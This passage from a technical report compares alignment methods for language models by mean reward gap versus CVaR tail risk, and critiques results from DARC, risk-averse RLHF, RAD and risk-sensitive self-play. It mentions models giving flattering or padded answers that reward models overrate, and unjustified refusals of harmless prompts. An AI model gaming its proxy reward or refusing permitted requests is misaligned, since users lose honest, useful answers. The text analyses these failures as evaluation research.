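The two CVaRs are equal when 0.6 = 0.355/α, which gives α ≈ 0.59. B has the higher CVaR at every smaller tail fraction, and A at every larger one.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.50 | B |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.50 | B |
| 0.1 | −3.00 | −0.05 | B |
| 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.18 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.29 | B |
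| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.34 | A |
| 1 (the mean) | 0.60 | 0.36 | A |

A comes out ahead only when the average covers more than half of all outcomes, so the exact choice of α hardly matters here.

Which method has the higher win rate depends on how wins are counted. If a win is a positive reward gap, B wins on 95% of prompts and A on 90%. But if human judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 66% of comparisons and B about 59%, because judges often pick the reference when B leads by only 0.4 points.

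With 80 prompts and independent failures, the sample would rank the methods in the wrong order about 4% of the time on the mean gap and less than 1% of the time on CVaR at 0.1. CVaR is more reliable here because the difference between the tails is so large, even though tails are usually harder to estimate than means.

### How much spread a higher mean can pay for

For normally distributed gaps with standard deviation σ, CVaR is

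CVaR_α = mean − kσ, with k = φ(z)/α

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. The multiplier k depends only on the tail fraction.

| α | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.76 | 2.06 | 2.67 |

The multiplier is how much a method's mean gap must rise to keep the same CVaR when the standard deviation of its gaps rises by one point. At α = 0.1 it is 1.76, so a rise of more than 0.28 in the standard deviation outweighs a gain of 0.5 in the mean. At α = 0.01, a rise of more than 0.19 is enough.

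For example, a cautious method might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a bolder one a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The bolder method's mean is higher by 0.5 and its standard deviation by 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. Its CVaR, the mean minus k standard deviations, is therefore lower when k is above 1.25, which is the case for tail fractions below about 0.26. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the CVaR is −1.26 for the cautious method and −1.46 for the bolder one.

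*StepCOPS* (2026) reports such a difference in simulated walking robots, using total reward rather than a gap. Control policies chosen for their estimated mean earned 3,997 on average, with a standard deviation of 534. Policies chosen for their lower tail earned less on average, 3,638, with a standard deviation of 200, but had the higher CVaR at 0.1 in all seven environments.

As with the twenty gaps used earlier, the normal formula is too favourable when the lower tail is long. Method A has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the formula predicts a CVaR of −1.5 at α = 0.1 instead of −3. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the limit is

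CVaR_α ≥ mean − σ · √((1 − α)/α)

In the reweighting formula, the permitted weights have a mean of 1 and never exceed 1/α, so their variance is at most 1/α − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they can lower the mean by at most √(1/α − 1) standard deviations. This multiplier is exactly 3 at α = 0.1, and Method A reaches the limit, with a CVaR of 0.6 − 3 · 1.2 = −3. At α = 0.01 the multiplier is 9.9, nearly four times the value for a normal distribution. Knowing the mean and standard deviation is therefore not enough to rule out the average and the tail ranking two methods differently.

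### When a reversal is impossible

One method has second-order stochastic dominance over another if its CVaR is at least as high at every tail fraction α. The mean is the CVaR at α = 1, so the dominant method's mean is also at least as high. If one method has a higher mean but the other has a higher CVaR at some α, neither dominates the other.

An older definition of dominance requires the dominant method's average shortfall, E[(η − G)₊], to be no larger than the other method's for every target η. This implies the first definition because, at every threshold, an average shortfall that is no larger makes the expression maximised in the CVaR formula no smaller. In *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Dominance also means that everyone who prefers higher outcomes and dislikes risk would choose the dominant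 method, however strongly they dislike risk.

To check for dominance between two samples of equal size, we sort each method's gaps from worst to best and compare the running totals at each position. System A and System B, the ten-prompt examples in the background section, have the same mean gap of 0.5. The worst gap is −0.6 for System A and −4.9 for System B, the worst two add up to −1.0 and −5.0, and System A's total stays higher until both reach 5.0 at the tenth gap. System A therefore dominates on that sample, and no tail fraction favours System B.

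VaR can still disagree with dominance, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out. Suppose one method always matches the reference, while another has a gap of −2 on 5% of prompts and +0.1 on the rest. The first method has the higher CVaR at every tail fraction, including α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean and the lead is 0.005. But at α = 0.1 VaR ranks the second method higher, at 0.1 against 0.

If the gaps are normal, one method dominates another when its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger. A method with a larger standard deviation cannot dominate, though it may fall behind only at tail fractions too small for anyone to use. For example, a method whose mean is 0.5 higher and whose standard deviation is 0.05 larger falls behind only when k exceeds 10, which corresponds to tail fractions below about 10⁻²³.

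Neither method A nor method B dominates the other, so choosing between them takes a judgement about how much the tail matters. One summary that needs no tail fraction is the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed that it never contradicts second-order dominance. This summary is 0.24 for A and 0.31 for B, which favours B, but someone who cares less about risk could still reasonably choose A.

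### From dominance to a statistical test

Strict dominance is too demanding for noisy data. At the smallest tail fractions, the comparison depends on the single worst gap in each sample, so one unlucky response can rule out dominance. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how badly dominance fails. They applied their test to scores for the models' responses rather than to gaps from a reference.

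Each model has a curve of α · CVaR_α against the tail fraction α, which starts at zero and ends at the mean. Squaring the difference between two models' curves and adding it up over all tail fractions gives a total. The violation ratio for "X dominates Y" is the share of that total from the tail fractions where Y's curve is higher. It is 0 if X dominates and 1 if Y does, and the ratios for the two directions add up to 1.

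For Methods A and B, the ratio is 0.67 for "A dominates B" and 0.33 for "B dominates A". B comes closer to dominance, although it has the lower mean. Nitsure and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and B would pass only the loosest of them. They also proposed a relative test that needs no cut-off:

1. Compute the violation ratio for every pair of models.
2. Average each model's ratios against all the others. A low average is good.
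3. Resample the scores 1,000 times to estimate the error in the difference between two models' averages.
4. Give a model a win over another if its average is lower by more than the error allows, with a stricter significance level when there are more pairs.
5. Rank the models by their number of wins.

The original theory treats the models' samples as independent. If the models answered the same prompts, the evaluator needs the paper's corrected variance formula or a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts.

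The main experiment compared 12 models, all since superseded, on 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics measured how well each response matched an expected answer. The researchers replaced each metric value with its rank among all the models' responses, then combined each response's ranks into one score. Flan-T5 came 6th by mean win rate but last by the second-order test. When the scores came from ChatGPT's judgements instead, the second-order test ranked Flan-T5 11th.

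Nitsure and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's fall from its win-rate ranking to the fact that the win rate doesn't measure the size of losses. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about tails in particular. A first-order version of the test, which compares quantiles across the whole distribution, also put Flan-T5 11th, so most of its fall didn't depend on the extra weight that second-order dominance gives to bad outcomes. On a separate toxicity test with five models, the first-order and second-order rankings were identical for toxic and harmless prompts combined.

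The relative test can also favour the method with the worse tail. In a simulation of two normal distributions, one had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The wider distribution's violation ratio is 0.45, which is below one half, so the test ranks it first. But the narrower distribution has the higher CVaR at every tail fraction below about 0.70. At α = 0.1, its CVaR is −1.76, compared with −3.01 for the wider one. The test gives little weight to small tail fractions because it compares α · CVaR_α, which shrinks towards zero as α does. The CVaR curves are therefore more useful to an evaluator who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes.

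When models are ranked by an average over all opponents, adding or removing a third model can also change the order of the other two, even though neither of their score distributions has changed.

Later work extends the use of dominance. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests first-order dominance on several metrics at once to account for how they vary together. Chittepu and colleagues use first-order dominance as a training constraint, applied to costs rather than reward gaps.

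### Failures rarer than the tail fraction

The mean and CVaR must also rank two methods the same way when nearly all outcomes of both methods reach the same ceiling. Bourigault and colleagues prove this for the total reward of a workflow, and the same argument applies to gaps.

Let c be the highest possible gap, and suppose that the share of outcomes below c is smaller than α. Every quantile from α upwards then equals c. Starting from the formula for CVaR as an average of quantiles,

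α · CVaR_α = ∫₀^α VaR_u du = ∫₀¹ VaR_u du − ∫_α¹ c du = mean − (1 − α)c

and therefore

CVaR_α = [mean − (1 − α)c]/α

When the tail contains every failure and the rest of it consists of outcomes at the ceiling, the difference in CVaR between two methods with the same ceiling is the difference in their means divided by α. At α = 0.1, the difference in CVaR is ten times the difference in means. The two differences always have the same sign, so CVaR ranks the methods in the same order as the mean.

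CVaR can fail to distinguish a rare, severe failure from a more common, milder one when α is large enough to include every failure. Suppose one method has a gap of −9 on 1% of prompts, another has a gap of −4 on 2%, and both have a gap of +1, the maximum, on all other prompts. Both have a mean of 0.9 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, CVaR is −9 for the first method and −4 for the second.

The shared ceiling is essential. The formula also holds when the share of failures exactly equals α, so it applies to Methods A and B at α = 0.1, but A's ceiling is 1 and B's is 0.4. A's higher ceiling gives it the higher mean but no advantage in the tail.

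In the simplest case, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, CVaR can repeat the ranking by mean or produce a tie, but it can never reverse the ranking. If the failure rate is p, CVaR is 1 − p/α when p is below α and zero otherwise. At α = 0.1, failure rates of 2% and 5% give CVaRs of 0.8 and 0.5, in the same order as the means, while failure rates of 12% and 30% both give zero.

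The rare-failure result helps explain why tail-based sampling had no advantage over mean-based sampling on the financial questions described earlier. Bourigault and colleagues found that the two methods allocated model calls identically on 45% to 51% of those questions.

Reward gaps seldom have a ceiling that most outcomes reach, because reward-model scores are continuous and the reference response varies. The main exception is a gap measured against the best available answer, because that gap can't exceed zero. If a method picks that answer at least 90% of the time, its CVaR at 0.1 is ten times its mean gap.

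The mean and CVaR often rank two methods the same way when both methods' outcomes outside the tail are close to a shared ceiling c. If all these outcomes lie within δ of c, the averages outside the two tails differ by at most δ. The mean and CVaR must then agree whenever the means differ by more than (1 − α)δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a difference of more than 0.09 in the means is enough.

### Features of alignment methods that could cause reversals

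The mean and CVaR can rank two methods in opposite orders only if one method does better outside the tail and worse inside it. Several features of alignment methods could cause this. In the table, "shown" means that a calculation or experiment demonstrates the disagreement, and "conjectured" means that the mechanism is plausible but the evidence cited here doesn't establish it for language-model reward gaps.

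| Feature | How it could raise the mean and lower the tail | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less consistent answers | A higher average comes with more spread | Shown for simulated robots, on total reward; conjectured for reward gaps |
| Stronger optimisation of a proxy | Most answers improve, but more of the selected ones are bad answers that the proxy overrates | Shown in an invented example; conjectured for real reward models |
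| Uneven prompt coverage | Training helps common kinds of request and harms others | Harm to some tasks shown; reversal conjectured |
| Refusals on some prompts | A refusal scores far below a useful reference answer | Conjectured |

The example of proxy optimisation, best-of-n with a faulty top 1%, is invented. Experiments with real reward models have found that accuracy falls as n grows on some programming problems, but a fall in average accuracy doesn't show that the mean and CVaR rank two methods differently. Even if an experiment found that they did, that result wouldn't by itself identify the cause.

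The evidence on prompt coverage comes from developers' accounts of training particular models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one unfiltered set of preference prompts noticeably degraded other abilities, most visibly coding. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), leaving mathematics prompts in this stage of training caused a 2% drop on AIME25, a set of competition problems. The paper also reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Both accounts show harm outside the main target of the training, but neither measures the distribution of the reward gap, so the average gap might have risen or fallen.

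The effect of refusals depends on which requests the model refuses. Suppose a method gains 0.6 points on 96% of prompts but refuses the other 4%, all of them harmless, with a gap of −4 on each. Its mean gap is 0.42 and its CVaR at 0.1 is −1.24. A method that gains 0.3 on every prompt has a mean and CVaR of 0.3, so it ranks lower on the mean but higher on CVaR. If the refused requests were dangerous and the reference model had complied, a good scorer would give the refusals positive gaps, and refusing could improve both figures. To check whether unjustified refusals caused a reversal, an evaluator can have people label each refusal as justified or not, then recompute both criteria without the unjustified ones. If the two methods then rank the same way on mean and CVaR, those refusals caused the reversal.

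## What comparisons of alignment methods have found

Four studies from 2026 report tail results for competing alignment methods, along with an average or something close to one. Zou and colleagues measured the tail of human ratings, Liu and colleagues the tail of a learned reward, Chittepu and colleagues the tail of a learned cost of harm, and Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, the tail of a win rate. None of the four studies computes the CVaR of the reward gap.

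The table gives one comparison from each study. In the last two columns, the figure for the first method comes first.

| Study | Model and prompts | Scorer | Tail | Methods | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 prompts | Human raters, 0 to 10 | Rating: worst 10% of prompts | DARC-ε, robust DPO | 8.08, 8.17 | 7.62, 7.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-70M, film reviews | Sentiment classifier, 0 to 1 | Reward: worst 20% of responses to each prompt | Trained for α = 0.1, for α = 0.9 | 0.79, 0.89 (worst 80%) | 0.66, 0.29 |
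| Chittepu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, BeaverTails prompts | Learned cost model | Cost: worst 10% of all responses | RAD with CVaR weights, Safe RLHF | First is worse | First is better |
| Horwitz and colleagues | One shared base model, 100 random prompts | Language-model judge and cost model | Win rate: worst 12.5% of prompts | Entropic training, ordinary training | First is higher | 37.1%, 27.1% |

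Three of the four rows show a reversal, but only because the table lists the comparisons most relevant to the question. Within each study, the mean and the tail agreed at least as often as they disagreed.

The studies also differ in how independent the scorer was of the method being tested. Zou and colleagues used a reward model to pick responses and had people rate them, which is the safest arrangement. Liu and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues scored their main results with the same reward or cost models they had trained against, so some of the reported improvement may come from responses that those models overrate.

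### How DARC picks a response

DARC changes how best-of-n selects a response, without changing the language model. It gives each candidate several scores, ideally from different people. When no human ratings are available, a rewriting model produces about eight paraphrases of the response, and a reward model scores them all. DARC treats a response as risky if its score varies widely with the wording.

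The basic rule picks the candidate with the highest entropic measure of its scores, at β = 1. Two variants add a second condition. DARC-τ first discards candidates whose mean exceeds their entropic measure by more than a set amount. DARC-ε keeps every candidate within 0.25 of the best entropic measure, then picks the one whose scores vary least. With three invented candidates and five raters, three rules make three different choices:

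| Ratings | Mean | Entropic measure | Standard deviation | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 5 | 8.2 | 6.54 | 1.79 | Highest mean |
| 9, 9, 8, 7, 7 | 8.0 | 7.64 | 1.00 | DARC |
| 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 | 7.6 | 7.48 | 0.55 | DARC-ε |

The spread of the reward model's scores across rewrites of an answer is a rough substitute for the spread of human ratings. Across prompts, the two had a rank correlation of 0.65, and 64 of the 100 prompts with the widest spread on one measure were also in the top 100 on the other. Some of the mismatches matter for the tail. Raters disagreed sharply about an answer to a probability question that broke off before giving the result, with a standard deviation of 1.64. The reward model's scores did not vary, because rewording a truncated answer leaves it truncated. An error in the opposite direction was harmless. People rated a correct answer to a riddle unanimously,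 while the reward model's scores varied widely.

### Human ratings of DARC and its rivals

Five people rated each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. Zou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each prompt, then took the mean and the CVaR of those averages across prompts. This is the third level of averaging described earlier, with ratings in place of gaps. The table gives eight of their thirteen methods. Robust DPO is a version of DPO that allows for some preference labels being wrong, here a tenth of them. DeAL uses the reward model to steer the text as the language model generates it, and RBoN is best-of-n with a bonus for text to which the language model assigns high probability.

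| Method | Mean rating | CVaR at 0.1 | Average spread among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 6.73 | 0.67 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 7.26 | 0.62 |
| DeAL | 7.83 | 7.08 | 0.72 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 | 0.60 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 7.46 | 0.58 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 | 0.55 |
| Robust DPO, best-of-n | 8.17 | 7.20 | 0.69 |
| Robust DPO, DARC-ε | 8.15 | 7.60 | 0.58 |

Robust DPO with best-of-n has the highest mean of all thirteen methods, but DARC-ε on the original model beats it by 0.42 points in the worst tenth. The last two rows make a cleaner comparison because they apply different selection rules to the same language model. Switching from best-of-n to DARC-ε lowered the mean by 0.02 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by 0.40.

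The mean and CVaR agree on which method is better in 55 of the 77 pairs of methods with different means. In only six of the 22 pairs where they disagree do the methods differ by at least 0.1 points on both measures. All three versions of DARC beat ordinary best-of-n on both. The main reversal disappears on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed most, where DARC-ε leads robust DPO on both the mean (8.34 to 8.25) and CVaR (7.60 to 7.02).

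Zou and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. If the prompt averages are roughly normally distributed, the gap between each method's mean and its CVaR implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 for robust DPO and 0.26 for DARC-ε. With 500 prompts, the 95% margin would then be about ±0.05 for the difference in means and ±0.10 for the difference in CVaR, so robust DPO would still lead on the mean and DARC-ε on CVaR. However, the number of prompts is unclear, because the ratings are described as covering MT-Bench, which has 80 prompts, while the counts of wins and losses add up to 500. With 80 prompts, the margins would be ±0.13 and ±0.26. DARC-ε would still be better in the tail, but robust DPO's lead of 0.09 on the mean could be chance.

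Rater noise also affects the tail. An average of five ratings with a spread of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.25. Even if every DARC-ε response were equally good, this noise would put the worst tenth of prompt averages about 0.43 below the mean. The reported shortfall is 0.46, so rating error could account for nearly all of DARC-ε's measured tail, leaving surprisingly little real variation between prompts. For robust DPO, noise alone would produce a shortfall of about 0.54, compared with the reported 0.97. The reversal therefore doesn't look like an effect of noisy ratings, but the CVaR of 7.62 is weak evidence of how bad DARC-ε's worst answers are.

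Changing the rewrites produced another, smaller reversal. The standard rewrites keep the style of the response, so they also keep any padding or flattery that the reward model overrates. Zou and colleagues replaced half of them with versions that removed these features. The mean rating fell from 8.08 to 7.96, while CVaR rose from 7.62 to 7.71. On a set of prompts chosen to expose such flaws in the reward model, the change raised CVaR from 6.87 to 7.35, compared with 5.83 for best-of-n.

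### From ratings to a gap

For each prompt, Zou and colleagues calculated something close to a reward gap by subtracting the average rating of the best-of-n response from that of the DARC-ε response. They sorted the prompts into five groups of 100 by how much raters had disagreed about the best-of-n response.

| Disagreement about the best-of-n response | Average difference | DARC-ε better | Tie | DARC-ε worse |
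|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.125 | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Second fifth | 0.236 | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Middle fifth | 0.451 | 34 | 55 | 11 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.755 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.037 | 51 | 45 | 4 |

DARC-ε helped most where people disagreed most. In the fifth with the least disagreement, it made almost no difference, probably because both rules often picked the same candidate.

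With best-of-n as the reference, these differences are gaps in human ratings, and their mean is 0.52. DARC-ε did worse on 44 of the 500 prompts. The worst tenth contains 50 prompts, so it would consist of those 44 losses and six ties. Each response has five whole-number ratings, so the smallest possible loss in mean rating is 0.2, and the CVaR of the gap is at most about −0.18. The exact value depends on the sizes of the 44 losses, which can't be determined from the counts.

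Subtracting one reported CVaR from the other gives a very different result, 7.62 − 6.73 = +0.89. This is an empirical example of the inequality derived earlier, in which the difference between two CVaRs is never below the CVaR of the gap. DARC-ε raised the quality of the worst answers by almost a point but still gave a worse answer than best-of-n on about one prompt in eleven. Someone choosing a system for new users would care mainly about the improvement in the worst answers, while someone replacing a deployed best-of-n system would also want to know how often answers got worse.

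The exact counts are uncertain. In a check of whether the results depended on the rating scale, Zou and colleagues report an average gain for DARC-ε over best-of-n of only 0.13, with 259 wins, 166 ties and 75 losses. The two sets of figures appear to describe the same comparison and can't both be right. With 75 losses, the worst tenth would contain only losses, so the CVaR of the gap is negative with either set of figures.

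In an automated test, a reward model scored a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on AlpacaEval prompts. The scores initially seem to show a more striking reversal.

| Selection rule | Mean reward | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 6.31 | 5.11 |
| Highest CVaR across rewrites | 5.73 | 5.16 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 5.81 | 5.23 |
| DARC | 5.92 | 5.38 |
| DARC-τ | 6.11 | 5.43 |
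| DARC-ε | 6.18 | 5.51 |

Best-of-n has the highest mean and the lowest CVaR, while the five cautious rules rank in the same order on both measures. If the reward model that selected best-of-n's responses had also produced the scores in both columns, best-of-n would score at least as high as every other rule on every prompt, and its CVaR could not be the lowest. So either another model made the selection or the CVaR column uses a different score. The paper's definition of CVaR allows a score already reduced for uncertainty, which would favour the cautious rules by design. The table is therefore weak evidence that the mean and tail of one reward conflict.

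The same results suggest caution about training or selecting for CVaR directly. The rule that picked the candidate with the highest CVaR across its rewrites lowered mean reward by 0.58 points and had the lowest CVaR across prompts of the five cautious rules. The tail across rewrites of one response differs from the tail across prompts, and with only about eight rewrites, the worst tenth is a single score.

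### Training for a chosen tail fraction

Unlike DARC, which acts after training, the risk-averse RLHF method that Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024 makes the training itself risk-averse. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method samples responses, ranks them by reward, and updates the model using only the low-reward ones. It aims to maximise the average of the prompts' CVaRs, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The developer has to fix the tail fraction before each run, and so has to train another model to get a stricter one later.

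Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the tail fraction α as an input. They added five sets of adjustments to the network's attention layers and a small network that mixes them according to the requested α. These additions increased the parameter count by about 1% and the training time by about 8%. They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between.

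The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, with five training runs per method. The three tasks were responding harmlessly to unsafe requests, continuing film reviews positively, and continuing risky text without toxicity. All the figures are CVaRs of the reward, and higher is better. The results do not include a mean, so the closest substitute is the CVaR at 0.8.

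| Training | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Risk-averse, for α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| Risk-averse, for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

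On the film reviews, the model trained for the worst tenth (α = 0.1) scored 0.37 higher in the tail and 0.10 lower near the average than the model trained for the worst nine-tenths (α = 0.9). On the other two tasks, the α = 0.1 model scored higher on both measures.

That second result is odd if training worked as intended. A model trained well for α = 0.9 should be hard to beat at α = 0.8, but on the safety task it lost by 0.40, about three standard errors. The penalty for moving away from the reference model may partly explain this, because it counts in training but not in the test. Otherwise, the cautious training was probably just a better procedure, in which case the gain in the tail involved no trade-off.

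The reversal on film reviews is shakier than the table suggests. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.25, so the loss of 0.10 is well within the noise, and the gain of 0.37 is about 2.3 standard errors. The figures also fail a simple check. For the model trained for α = 0.9, the worst 80% of responses average 0.89 and the worst 60% average 0.69. The responses between those two points must then average

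(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49

But these scores are probabilities of positive sentiment and can't exceed 1. The toxicity figures for the model trained for α = 0.9 have a similar problem, because the responses in the worst 60% but not the worst 40% would have to average more than the maximum score of zero. The columns could be consistent if they came from different training runs or if the estimator was not the usual one. Until that is clear, the film-review result is weak evidence of a reversal.

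At each of the four values of α it had not been trained on, the adjustable model's score on the safety task was within 0.04 points of the score of a risk-averse model trained specifically for that value. Asking an untrained model to be careful by stating the risk level in the prompt scored only 0.98 at α = 0.2, while blending the outputs of two separately trained models scored 7.20.

The adjustable model's row combines results from two settings of the same network, 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8. For a user, these are two systems. The row shows that one network can replace several, but it can't show what any one setting gains in the tail and loses on average.

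Because the reward models had also supplied the training signal, Liu and colleagues used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare the responses. On the safety task at α = 0.2, it chose the specially trained models' responses over the adjustable model's 56% of the time, although their CVaRs differed by only 0.04. On the other two tasks the split was close to even. These win rates don't measure the tail, but they support the claim that the adjustable model is nearly as good, with a somewhat larger shortfall on safety.

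### Constraining the whole cost distribution

Safe RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues set out to improve, uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. It maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost of harm below a limit. Their alternative, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the average with a comparison of quantiles. Line up the costs of the trained model's responses and of the reference model's responses, each from lowest to highest, and write Q(q) for the cost at position q. Training then requires

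∫₀¹ w(q) · (Q_ref(q) − Q_model(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

where w sets how much each position counts and κ is the improvement demanded, 10 in the experiments. A high cost is bad, so the CVaR version puts all the weight on the most costly tenth.

The plus sign weakens this requirement because it counts positions where the model improved on the reference and ignores those where it got worse. With equal weights, a model could meet the requirement by lowering the cost at each position in its safest half by 20 points, whatever happened to its worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk is guaranteed to fall by at least κ only if no position gets worse. They observe that such deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, but this is not guaranteed.

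They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting and compared the results with Safe RLHF. A positive number in the table means that RAD had the lower cost, and the margins are standard deviations over the three runs. The weights are not normalised, so the two columns of differences are on different scales and only their signs can be compared.

| RAD weighting | Average cost | Cost under RAD's own weighting | Responses judged safe |
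|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 92% |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 97% |
| Rising as a power | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 96% |
| Rising linearly | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 94% |
| Rising exponentially | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 96% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 96% |

Of Safe RLHF's responses, 93% were safe. Another version, which concentrated its weight around a single quantile as VaR does, did worse than Safe RLHF on both measures. Only 88% of its responses were safe, and its results varied widely between runs.

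The CVaR row shows the best-supported reversal in the four studies. With only three runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, but both CVaR intervals still exclude zero. They run from roughly −19.5 to −5.6 for average cost and from 31 to 82 for the worst tenth. The power weighting has the same signs, but both of its intervals include zero. The exponential and Wang weightings did better than Safe RLHF on both measures and the linear one did worse on both, again with intervals that include zero.

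This result also has a plausible explanation. CVaR weights give no credit for making an already harmless response more harmless, whereas Safe RLHF does because the change lowers the average cost. Consistent with this, the CVaR version produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF (97% against 93%) despite its higher average cost, which probably came mostly from responses that were safe anyway. However, it won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness reward than Safe RLHF did.

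All these costs come from the cost model used in training. A more independent test used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Each figure varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between runs, so there may be no real difference. The exponential weighting had a clearer advantage, 28.0% to 19.9%. HarmBench win rates don't measure how severe the worst responses were, so they can't confirm or refute the improvement in the tail.

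RAD's comparison with the reference model also differs from a reward gap, because RAD matches the two models' responses by rank and not by prompt. The difference in CVaR between the two cost distributions is therefore a best case for the gap, as it was for DARC.

### Playing against an opponent

Horwitz and colleagues use no reward model and treat alignment as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. Ordinary training looks for a model that no opponent can beat on average. The risk-sensitive version replaces the average over the opponent's responses with the entropic measure or CVaR, so a response has to do well against the opponent's strongest responses. In both cases a model can train by playing against itself. The usual proof that self-play finds the equilibrium requires the two payoffs to add up to 1,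 which they no longer do after the risk adjustment. Horwitz and colleagues show that self-play still finds the equilibrium, because adding a constant to every payoff shifts the risk measure by the same constant.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of one base model on a public safety dataset. They tested each copy against eight opponents: five versions of the base model with different amounts of randomness, and three unrelated models. A copy beat an opponent only if a language-model judge preferred its response and a cost model rated it safer. This gave each copy a win rate on each prompt, and the CVaR is its average win rate over the prompts where it did worst. The table gives the CVaR at 0.125 for four groups of 100 prompts.

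| Training | Random prompts | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic, weaker | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Entropic, stronger | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR at 0.125 | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

The stronger entropic setting had the best tail in every group. Training with CVaR at 0.125 did worse on this same criterion than training with CVaR at 0.25 in three of the four groups. This is less surprising because training takes the tail over an opponent's responses, whereas the test takes it over prompts. A smaller tail fraction in training also leaves fewer responses to learn from.

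The paper's results for the tail are mixed, although it describes the improvement as consistent. At a tail fraction of 0.25, the five risk-sensitive versions (these four and one trained with a different optimiser) beat ordinary training in 13 of 20 comparisons. They did better in nine of the ten comparisons on random and conflict prompts, but in only four of the ten on prompts about severe or mild harm. The sampling error is also large. A tail of 12.5% contains about twelve prompts out of 100, and the margins for the first and third figures for random prompts are ±12.3 and ±9.5, about the size of the difference between the two figures. Each prompt's win rate is also noisy because it is measured against only eight opponents, and this noise makes the tail look worse than it is for every method.

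Horwitz and colleagues summarise robustness as the CVaR at 0.25 divided by the mean. Averaged over the four groups, this ratio was 65.6% for ordinary training, 69.7% for the stronger entropic setting and between 66.1% and 67.6% for the others. The base model scored 18.3%.

The ratios can also settle whether the tail improved at the expense of the mean. Let M be the mean win rate of the ordinary model on random prompts. Its CVaR at 0.25 is 0.556M. The stronger entropic model's CVaR is 6.6 points higher and equals 61.9% of its own mean, so its mean is

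(0.556M + 6.6)/0.619 ≈ 0.90M + 10.7

This is greater than M unless M exceeds about 105%, which is impossible for a win rate, so the entropic model's mean was also higher. The same calculation gives the same result for the other three groups, which means that the mean and the tail agree in all four. They also agree where risk-sensitive training failed, because the weaker entropic setting lowered both on mild-harm prompts.

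This doesn't show that cautious training generally preserves average performance. A win rate can't exceed 100%, and the opponents included a version of the base model so random that its text was close to gibberish. Both methods probably won most comparisons outside the tail, and when outcomes outside the tail are close to the same ceiling, the mean and CVaR tend to rank methods the same way.

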